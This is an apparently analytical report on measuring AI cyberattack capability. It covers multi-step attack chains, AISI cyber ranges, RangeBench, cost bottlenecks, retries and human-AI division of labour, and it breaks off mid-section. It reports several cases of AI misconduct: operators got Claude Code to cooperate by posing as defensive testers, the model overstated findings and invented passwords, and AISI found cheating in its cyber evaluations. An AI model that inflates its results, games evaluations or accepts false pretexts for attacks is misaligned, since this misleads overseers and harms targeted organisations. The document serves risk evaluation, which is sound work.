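A cyberattack on a company's network seems to clearly fit the conjunctive rule, because the attacker has to get in, move from machine to machine and do something harmful at the end, and failure at any stage can stop the attack. Evaluators can test the stages separately with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system and retrieves hidden text. They can also test a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. Comparing the two kinds of result gives some evidence of how the stages combine.

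### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack needs *n* steps in a fixed order. Let P(2 | 1) be the success rate at step 2 among attempts that have completed step 1, and so on. The probability of completing the whole chain is

P(end to end) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(n | 1, …, n − 1)

The formula holds whenever an attack needs every step, even if the steps depend on one another. To use it, an evaluator has to know how often a model succeeds at each step after completing the earlier ones. Success rates from separate tests give those numbers only if the steps are independent. In that case, if each step has reliability *p*, the formula reduces to *p*^*n*.

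End-to-end success is the share of a model's attempts that complete the whole task. Chain progress is the average share of steps completed across all attempts, including unfinished ones. If each attempt stops at its first failure, it completes p + p² + … + pⁿ steps on average. The table shows both scores for a chain of 32 steps.

| Reliability of each step | End-to-end success | Average steps completed | Chain progress |
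|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 48% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | 73% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies end-to-end success by more than five, but chain progress less than doubles. A developer who tracks only end-to-end success will see almost no improvement for a long time and then a steep rise, while chain progress climbs steadily.

The gap between end-to-end success and chain progress also depends on where a hard step falls. Suppose 31 of the 32 steps always succeed and one succeeds 30% of the time. End-to-end success is 30% wherever the hard step falls. If it comes first, the average attempt completes 9.6 steps, so chain progress is also 30%. If it comes last, the average attempt completes 31.3 steps, so chain progress is 98%.

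Chain progress is also averaged over attempts, so one attempt that completes all 32 steps and another that completes none average 50%, the same as two attempts that each complete 16. The difference matters to a company under attack, because only the first pair includes a successful attack.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates the takeover of a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack begins with the attacker already inside the network, so the range does not test a model's ability to break in.

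AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this checkpoint was also the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges.

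If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 of 10 attempts would imply a reliability of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 of 10 would imply about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double end-to-end success. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, or about 92% to 98.7% per step.

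The average number of steps completed can be used to check whether the steps are equally hard. If every step had a reliability of 96.3%, Mythos Preview should have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, compared with the predicted 12. Similarly, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten attempts. On a chain of equally hard steps, a model with that average should finish about 22% of the time, and would fail all ten attempts only about 9% of the time. With so few attempts this is weak evidence, but it suggests that many steps were easy for these models and that a few hard ones stopped them. The 96.3% is therefore best read as an average over steps of very unequal difficulty.

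Scores on isolated challenges are poor estimates of the step reliabilities in the formula. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. If every step of the range were that hard and the model had one independent try at each, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. It finishes more often than that, so the range must consist mostly of easier steps or give the model repeated chances at the hard ones within an attempt. An evaluator would have to match each isolated test to a step of the same difficulty before multiplying the scores.

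Scores on isolated tasks can also understate the gap between models. In a later AISI comparison, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, about three-quarters as many. But GPT-5.4 did not finish The Last Ones in any of its ten attempts. If success rates multiply across the 32 steps, a modest difference at each step would produce a much larger gap in how often the models finish.

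A failure early in a chain also hides the abilities that later steps would have tested. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, concerns the technology that runs industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office computing and did not finish the range, so, as AISI points out, the result does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Under the DINA model, a weak test-taker's other subskills stay hidden in the same way.

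More recent results are less detailed. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model can reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, its success does not show that it has the listed subskills, and evaluators have to read the record of the attempt to find out which steps it completed.

### RangeBench

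In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built many short chains instead of one long one. They started with 239 working reproductions of publicly known software vulnerabilities, which AI agents combined into simulated company networks with three layers and one vulnerable machine in each layer. The researchers kept a network only if an agent with instructions for each vulnerability could complete the whole attack. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, places each of 287 different chains in four networks of different sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges.

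Four language models attempted the ranges without those instructions. Each model had one attempt per range under each condition, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the main comparison, the models were given the network layout, the services to target, the vulnerabilities in those services and any passwords they needed. The entry, middle and final columns in the table show how often a model succeeded at each stage after completing the previous one.

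| Model | Entry | Middle, after entry | Final, after middle | End-to-end success | Chain progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 74% | 87% | 87% | 55.7% | 64.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 79% | 83% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58% | 77% | 81% | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 70% | 76% | 23.5% | 32.9% |

Kimi-K3 is the only model for which Jiang and colleagues report how often it reached the middle objective. The table's middle-objective rates for the other three models are calculated from chain progress, the average of the rates at which a model reaches the three objectives. For Kimi-K3, those rates are 73.8%, 64.2% and 55.7%, which average 64.6%.

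Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the attempts that got past the entry stage still failed later, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a gap that accumulates with depth. Success falls with depth because each further stage multiplies the overall success rate by a number below one, not because later stages are harder. The entry was the least reliable stage for all four models. If the later stages had been only as reliable as the entry, Kimi-K3 would have finished 40% of the ranges instead of 56%, and GPT-5.6-Luna 9% instead of 24%.

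The later stages may have gone better for several reasons. Their vulnerabilities may have been easier. The attempts that got past the entry stage may also have been on ranges whose products the model knew well. Finally, the benchmark counts refusals as failures, so a model that declined the task at the outset would lower the success rate only for the entry stage. The published results do not separate these explanations.

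The information a model receives matters more than its position in the chain. At the lowest level of information, a model received only the entry point's address and the objective. The middle level added the network layout, and the main comparison used the highest level.

| Model | Address and objective only | With network layout | With services, vulnerabilities and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
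| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Jiang and colleagues also published a collection of Kimi-K3's attempts, which shows where the information helped. The model got past the entry in 46% of attempts with the least information and in 74% with the most. Among those that got past it, the share that finished rose from 33% to 76%. Finding out what is on the network is therefore a separate subskill, and it seems to matter more after the entry than before it. The 56% is for a chain from which the evaluators removed most of that subskill. Jiang and colleagues add that naming public vulnerabilities may also help a model recall what it learned about them in training.

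Irrelevant machines also make the attack harder. For every model, end-to-end success was roughly ten percentage points lower on the largest networks, with about 50 visible machines, than on the smallest, with about 7. The drop was about a sixth of Kimi-K3's success rate (from 60.8% to 50.2%) and about a third of GPT-5.6-Luna's (from 29.0% to 19.2%).

RangeBench cannot show whether real attacks are conjunctive, because all its ranges are linear by design, with no branches or merges, and a model can reach each layer only through the one before it. The results show how large the factors in the product are when every step is necessary.

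### Bottlenecks measured by cost

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, divide an attack into seven phases, using a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the bottlenecks, which they define as phases that need at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

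Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 or later. For each phase of each attack, they estimated how many working days and how much money a median-skilled Google expert without AI tools would need to replicate it. At least two experts considered each attack. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and averaged each phase's share of the total cost.

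| Phase | Average share of resources | Cases in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |

The paper does not define the counts in the last column, but they appear to have this meaning. Removing one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, lowers the share for actions on objectives to 11%, so the averages over 13 attacks are not very stable.

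The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its phases, whereas its probability of success is the product of the phases' probabilities of success. An attack is conjunctive because it needs all seven phases, but a dollar saved in any phase lowers the total cost by a dollar. Weaponization makes up about 36% of the average attack's cost, so that share would be saved if AI made weaponization free and would remain if AI made every other phase free. An evaluator can therefore add up the savings across phases to find how much cheaper attacks have become.

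The step that takes the most time in an attack need not be the one most likely to fail. Suppose one phase takes 60 days and succeeds 95% of the time, while another takes two days and succeeds 20% of the time. The short phase causes most of the failures. A model that made the long phase instant would save an attacker two months but leave the success rate unchanged. A model that made the short phase reliable would raise end-to-end success fivefold but save at most two days per attempt.

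Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 unpublished challenges that target the bottlenecks. It solved 11, or 22%. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges in avoiding detection and attribution, 30% in developing malware, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to 11 of 50. If those are the counts, one more success would have doubled either of the two lowest rates. Rodriguez and colleagues judged from the overall results that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, without multiplying or averaging the four rates.

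### SaferAI's risk models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It estimates the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

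The models break down the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as initial access, lateral movement (moving between machines) and exfiltration (taking data out). Each model includes only the tactics that its kind of attack needs, so the phishing model leaves out lateral movement. Experts estimate the probability of success at each tactic given success at the previous one, and the model multiplies these estimates. This is the chain formula again, and it does not require the tactics to be independent.

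Some tactics contain several techniques, which the models combine in one of three ways. Suppose an attacker has two techniques that succeed independently, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3.

| Link | What the attacker needs | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques | 0.12 |
| OR | Either technique, and the attacker can try both | 0.58 |
| CHOICE | Either technique, but the attacker can try only one | 0.40 if they pick the better one |

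The OR probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). A single model can therefore be conjunctive between tactics and disjunctive within them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) advises modellers to leave out steps that are useful but not necessary. They should also leave out steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, because counting the same failure twice makes the product of the step probabilities too small. The paper also advises against steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. Splitting a step into smaller ones makes each easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but the modeller then has to list particular ways of carrying out the step, and will miss some that real attackers would use.

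These rules make the product valid, but they also determine in advance much of what an evaluator might want to learn. If a modeller includes a tactic only when its failure would make the attack fail, the model is conjunctive by construction. The model's success is therefore not evidence that attacks in general need every tactic in the catalogue, and Murray and colleagues say that attackers may skip some.

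One of their shortcuts is questionable in a multiplicative model. To save the experts' time, they did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85% without AI. This matters little for one step, since raising its probability from 85% to 100% increases the product by less than a fifth. But raising five steps from 85% to 100% would multiply the probability of success by about 2.3. A model that rarely makes mistakes would contribute this kind of small improvement at many easy steps of a long attack.

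The estimates rest mostly on judgement. Nine human experts made the estimates for one of the nine models, and a language model playing five different experts made the rest. The only evidence about AI ability comes from two benchmarks of technical tasks, even for steps such as deceiving people. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions. Their method is more useful for showing where an attack's success depends on an assumption about one step.

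### How one step changes the next

The steps of a real attack are seldom independent, because one circumstance can make many of them easier or harder at once. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack on many networks. Half are poorly maintained, and on these it succeeds at each step 99% of the time. On the other half it succeeds at each step 85% of the time. Its average reliability is 92%, which would give 7% end-to-end success (0.92^32) if every step were independent. Its actual success rate is 37%, because it completes about 72% of the attacks on poorly maintained networks and almost none of the others. Using only the average reliability can therefore make a model look much less dangerous than it is.

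An attack can also fail because its steps don't fit together. When Jiang and colleagues combined vulnerabilities at random, almost all of the networks ran properly, but only 4% allowed a complete attack, even though an agent had already exploited each vulnerability on its own. The main reason was that one stage did not give the attacker what the next stage needed. Matching what each stage provides to what the next requires raised the share to 43.5%, and also checking the practical conditions for each stage raised it to 60%. In the chain formula, a mismatch sets a conditional probability to zero, and testing the two stages separately would not reveal it.

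The quality of early work also affects the odds of success at later steps. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues set the probability of success at reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to 100%. An attacker who failed at it completely would never launch the attack, so they account for such failures by lowering the number of attempts. They include the quality of the reconnaissance in the probabilities of later steps. For example, a well-researched phishing message is more likely to fool its recipient. They treat preparing the tools for an attack in the same way, and sometimes also avoiding detection.

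This treatment lets strength at one stage offset weakness at another, even though it only multiplies success rates. Suppose an attack has three steps after reconnaissance, with success rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so it succeeds 21% of the time. If better reconnaissance raises the first rate to 0.7 and a loss of skill at the last step lowers the third to 0.5, the attack still succeeds 21% of the time. Better reconnaissance has made up for a loss at an unrelated step, although the attack still needs all three steps.

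Earlier steps can also make later ones harder. An attacker may complete a step but leave traces that get them caught three steps later. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't capture this, because each tactic is recorded only as a success or a failure. AISI's ranges don't capture it either, because they have no active defenders and don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 2% chance of ending the attack through detection, a model that finishes 60% of attempts without defenders would finish about 31% with them. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans ranges with monitoring and live responses.

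### Several routes to the same goal

The chain formula assumes that the attacker follows one path, but a real network may offer several. How much the alternatives help depends on where they occur in the attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has an independent 0.7 probability of succeeding at each.

| What the attacker can use | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| One way through each stage | 17% |
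| Two complete and separate chains | 31% |
| Two independent ways through each stage | 62% |

In the last two rows, the attacker has ten possible steps instead of five. With separate chains, a single failed step makes the successful steps in that chain useless. With alternatives at each stage, the attacker fails only if both alternatives at the same stage fail. A model with several moderate skills that apply to the same stage may therefore be more dangerous than its score on any one of them suggests.

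Alternatives help less when they fail for the same reason. If both ways through a stage depend on the same out-of-date program, a single update blocks both. The OR formula that Murray and colleagues use assumes independence within a tactic, so it can overstate how much a second technique helps. They also leave out multiple attack paths, which understates how much alternatives help across the whole attack. They made this simplification deliberately, since a full map of the paths through one network would need far more estimates than experts can supply and would describe only that network.

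Current ranges give little evidence about how often models find routes other than the intended one. Jiang and colleagues checked that each range has at least one working path but do not claim it is the only one. Evaluators could record which intended steps a model skipped in its successful attempts. If a model often succeeded without completing a step, that step would not be necessary, and the range would be less conjunctive than its design implies.

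### The level at which the chain is conjunctive

An attack is most clearly conjunctive when its steps are outcomes, such as gaining access or reaching the machine that holds the data. Even then, the required steps depend on where the attack starts and what it is meant to achieve. AISI's ranges give the attacker access at the start, so gaining it is not one of the 32 steps. In one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, criminals complete the first stage by buying stolen passwords. An attack meant only to take a website offline does not need to move through the company's network.

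Within a stage, the rule is often disjunctive, since an attacker may need only one of several techniques to work. Techniques depend on more general subskills, such as planning, writing code and making sense of an unfamiliar system, which can partly compensate for one another. For example, a better understanding of the target can make up for a weaker tool. RangeBench's results on information are consistent with this, although they cannot show whether the information replaced a missing subskill or only made existing ones more effective. The conjunctive rule therefore holds for stage outcomes, but it often fails for techniques and is mostly too strict for subskills.

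An attack's end-to-end success rate still cannot exceed the success rate at any required step, however the steps depend on one another. In RangeBench, GPT-5.6-Luna got past the entry stage in 44% of attempts, so it could not have completed more than 44% even with perfect skills at every later stage. This limit applies only when the success rates are measured on the same targets with the same resources, so evaluators cannot infer it from capture-the-flag scores alone.

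Model A scores 0.95 on three subskills and 0.30 on the fourth. If the fourth subskill is the only way to get through a required stage, Model A can complete the attack in at most 30% of single attempts. If one of its strong subskills offers another way through that stage, the stage succeeds at least 95% of the time, and the low score does not limit the attack.

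## What can replace a missing subskill

Model A may make up for its weak fourth subskill with one of its own strengths or with outside help. A restaurant, for example, needs both good cooking and accurate accounts. Better cooking won't correct the accounts, but the chef can hire a bookkeeper instead of learning to keep them.

An attack or a laboratory project may be conjunctive, meaning that it requires every subskill. It can still succeed when the AI model involved lacks one, because a software tool, a person or another attempt may supply it. Whether a gap in the model's profile blocks the task therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system.

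### The model, its tools and its operator

Suppose Model A's four scores are its success rates at the four independent steps of a task. A tool raises the fourth rate from 0.30 to 0.70. A human operator is mediocre at the first three steps and good at the fourth.

| Who does the task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 26% |
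| Model A with the tool | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Operator alone | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 11% |
| Model A and operator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |

In the last row, each step goes to whichever partner is better at it. If *m* is the model's success rate at a step and *h* is the operator's, the chance of completing the task is

P = max(m₁, h₁) × max(m₂, h₂) × max(m₃, h₃) × max(m₄, h₄)

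Every step is still necessary, but only one of the two partners has to be good at each.

An operator who performs better alone may still help a model less. Someone with success rates of 0.90 on the first three steps and 0.30 on the fourth would finish alone 22% of the time, twice as often as the operator in the table. But this person would add nothing to Model A, which is also weak at the fourth step.

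A test of the model alone shows what it can do without help. A test with tools is closer to an agent running on its own, and a test with an operator is closest to deliberate misuse. Results with an operator also depend on who the operator is, so Murray and colleagues specify an attacker in each of their cyberattack models, on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. They then estimate how much AI adds to what that attacker could already do. The same benchmark score can therefore imply different gains for different attackers.

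### Trying again

Repetition can also make up for a weak subskill. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that completes a whole task 5% of the time has a 56% chance of completing it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.95^16). Repeated attempts combine disjunctively, since one success is enough, even when each attempt requires every subskill.

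A model can also retry individual steps without restarting the whole task. With up to *k* tries at each step, the chance of finishing is the product of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the steps. With three tries per step, Model A succeeds at its weak step 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and at its strong steps almost always, so it finishes about 66% of the time instead of 26%. The table compares retrying steps with repeating the whole task, and adds Model B, which scores 0.75 on all four subskills.

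| Tries allowed | Model A, per step | Model A, whole task | Model B, per step | Model B, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 94% | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% | over 99% | 85% |
| 10 | 97% | 95% | over 99% | 98% |

Repeating single steps instead of the whole task helps Model B much more than Model A. Model B can fail at any step, so restarting the whole task discards a lot of successful work. Model A fails mostly at one step, and its other steps rarely need repeating. With enough tries, both models become reliable, and the difference between their profiles matters little.

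The formula applies to a single target with a fixed success rate. An average success rate of 5% over many targets can hide large differences between them, and these differences determine how much repeated attempts help.

| Attempts per target | 5% on every target | Rates spread evenly from 0 to 10% | 50% on a tenth of targets, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% | 10% |
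| 100 | 99% | 90% | 10% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this slowdown when language models made many attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved even after many attempts. They prove that the average failure rate after *k* attempts shrinks like k^(−b) for large *k* when the number of problems with a success rate near zero follows a matching power law. In the middle column of the table, *b* is 1, so once *k* is large, doubling it halves the remaining failures.

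An evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of many attempts from the spread of single-attempt success rates. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for this method than for fitting a curve to the averages. The spread is hardest to measure near zero, where it matters most. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all ten of ten attempts about 60% of the time, so an evaluator who sees ten failures can't rule out a 5% rate, which would give a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

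### When another attempt does not help

The formulas assume that someone can tell a failed attempt from a successful one. If a model produces 16 answers, each with a 5% chance of being right, there is a 56% chance that at least one is right. But if there is no way to check them, an answer picked at random still has only a 5% chance of being right. An unnoticed failure within a chain is worse, because the model goes on to the next step with, for example, a password that doesn't work.

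For retries to help, failures also have to be partly a matter of luck. Model A's 0.30 could mean that it succeeds 30% of the time on every target, or that it always succeeds on 30% of targets and never on the others. With three tries per step, it would finish 66% of the time in the first case and about 30% in the second. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by running several attempts on the same target. Murray and colleagues note that once an attacker has found a way to move between machines, the same method may work again, so later uses of the tactic are more likely to succeed.

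Finally, a failure must not end the operation. A locksmith practising at home can try a lock all day, but a burglar can't. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker caught. However many attempts the attacker plans, the chance of ever succeeding can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With *p* at 5% and *d* at 10%, the chance of success over 16 attempts falls from 56% to 32%, and further attempts could not raise it above 34%. Detection matters less for a step that needs only a few tries. With the same *d*, Model A's chance of getting through its weak step in three tries falls only from 66% to 61%. A need for stealth therefore reduces the benefit of repeated attempts most for a model with a very low success rate.

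An attacker with many possible victims can partly get around this limit, since being caught by one company may not stop an attack on the next. If an attack succeeds against one in ten companies, an attacker who tries thirty has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in each attack's chance of success "efficacy uplift". In their models, neither accounted for most of the estimated rise in risk across all the scenarios.

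### A division of labour in a real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that combined a model, tools and human operators. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations. It believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, testing weak points, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data.

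The operators chose the targets and built the framework that split each attack into small tasks and tracked its progress. They also got the model to cooperate by claiming to be security professionals running defensive tests. During an attack, they approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In a shorter account under the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

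Tools supplied another part. The group mostly used freely available security software, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own development work went mainly into connecting these tools to the model. Anthropic says the phases of the attack required the combination of general intelligence, the ability to act in a loop with little supervision, and access to tools. A conjunctive list like this can include requirements that no test of the model alone would measure.

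The share of work done by the AI does not show how much the operation needed people, since a ten-minute task can still be necessary. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators supplied a missing subskill, recognising failure, without which repeated attempts are of little use. The operators' approvals are harder to interpret, because some may have required judgement that the model lacked, while others may have been unnecessary caution.

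Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its description may understate what the operators contributed elsewhere. The campaign also shows how one failure can end many attempts at once. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over ten days the company banned the accounts it identified, regardless of which targets they were used against.

### When every step is required but anyone can do it

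*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic model of this kind of division of labour. A firm has a fixed sequence of steps, and the work has no value unless it completes all of them. A person can do a step alone, or an AI system can do it and a person then checks the result. The AI system can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

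For each step, the model needs the time *M* that a person takes to do it, the time *A* that a person takes to instruct the AI system and check one attempt, and the probability *q* that the AI system succeeds. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, and the worker repeats it until it succeeds. Its expected cost in human time is therefore

A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The firm chooses the arrangement with the lowest total time. Demirer and colleagues work through an example with three steps.

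| Step | Person's time (M) | Checking time (A) | AI success rate (q) | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and the AI system only the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If the AI system does all three as a chain, the total is 15.6. The chain succeeds in only 26% of attempts, so the worker needs about four on average, but checking each attempt takes four units. The AI system does the second step even though a person is much better at it, because stopping for the person would mean handling the demanding first step separately as well.

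A low score on one step therefore doesn't show that people won't use the AI system for it. In this example, the AI system does the second step whenever its success rate there exceeds about 0.12, so it does the step with a score of 0.30. If the rate rose from 0.11 to 0.13, the average of the three scores would barely change, but the AI system would go from doing one step to doing all three. Demirer and colleagues argue more generally that improvements in AI may change little until they cross a threshold at which the whole arrangement changes.

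A complete gap adds more time than a person takes to do the missing step. If the AI system could never do the second step, a person would do it in six units of time, but the total would rise by almost 20, from 15.6 to 35.4, because the chain would break. The position of the gap matters too. In another example, the firm has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI system does both and the total falls to about 24. The four steps and their scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to know the order of the work, as well as the subskill scores, to tell how much human help a model needs.

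Demirer and colleagues find similar patterns in data on ordinary jobs. AI systems do consecutive steps more often than chance predicts, and are more likely to do a step if they also do the neighbouring steps. For many occupations, the researchers used a language model to reconstruct the order of the tasks, but the patterns also appear in business processes that practitioners had documented. These correlations support the theoretical model but do not prove that savings in checking time cause the patterns.

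The theory assumes that checking always catches a failure, that a failed attempt wastes only time, and that a person can do any step the AI system can't. These assumptions may not hold for attackers. If each failed attempt at the three-step chain had a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, about 22% of attacks would be detected before they succeeded. An attacker might then prefer to have a person do the second step, even though this is slower. An attacker who cannot do that step has to rely on the AI system, with its 0.30 success rate.

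### Novices with a language model

Novices may be unable to do a step themselves or to check the AI's work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus.

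| Task | Internet only | Language models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rates for cloning and virus production are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Five more participants produced the virus with language models than without (14 versus 9), but one fewer completed all three tasks (4 versus 5).

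A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Cloning was the hardest task for the group with language models, and it capped the share who could complete all three. The models often gave the group wrong DNA sequences and materials. These participants made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but took about as long to request the correct ones. With so few successes, though, chance could also explain the pattern.

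Multiplying the success rates for the individual tasks would underestimate how many participants completed the whole sequence. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the success rate for virus production already accounts for cell culture. If cloning and virus production had been independent, about 2% of the internet group would have completed both, but 6.6% completed all three tasks. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so a higher success rate at one task raises the completion rate for the whole sequence only if the additional successes come from people who also complete the others.

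Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. Cubing 1.4 would not give the gain for the three core tasks, for the reasons above. Their estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

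Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded stages within the tasks, the exception being the last stage of cloning. This supports the view that the models helped people get started and get further, though not that they helped people complete more tasks. The evidence is weaker than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones.

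The participants could try each task as often as they liked, and for cloning they could get test results within a day. Most still failed to finish, so eight weeks of unlimited attempts did not make up for not knowing how to correct their errors. Participants with language models rated them less helpful as the study went on, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does.

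The trial cannot show how often a novice would succeed in a real project. It was easier than reality because participants did not carry out the tasks as one continuous workflow and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. But newer models or more practised users might produce larger gains, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. The trial also does not rule out a substantial gain in completing the whole sequence, because its interval for the direct comparison runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A similar trial would need roughly 1,200 people in each group, instead of about 77, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.4-fold gain over a 6.6% success rate.

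## How the choice of rule moves a capability threshold

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide from a set of test results whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's published accounts of its cybersecurity tests show how much that decision depends on the aggregation rule. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which it could do by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

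### Three skills and three benchmarks

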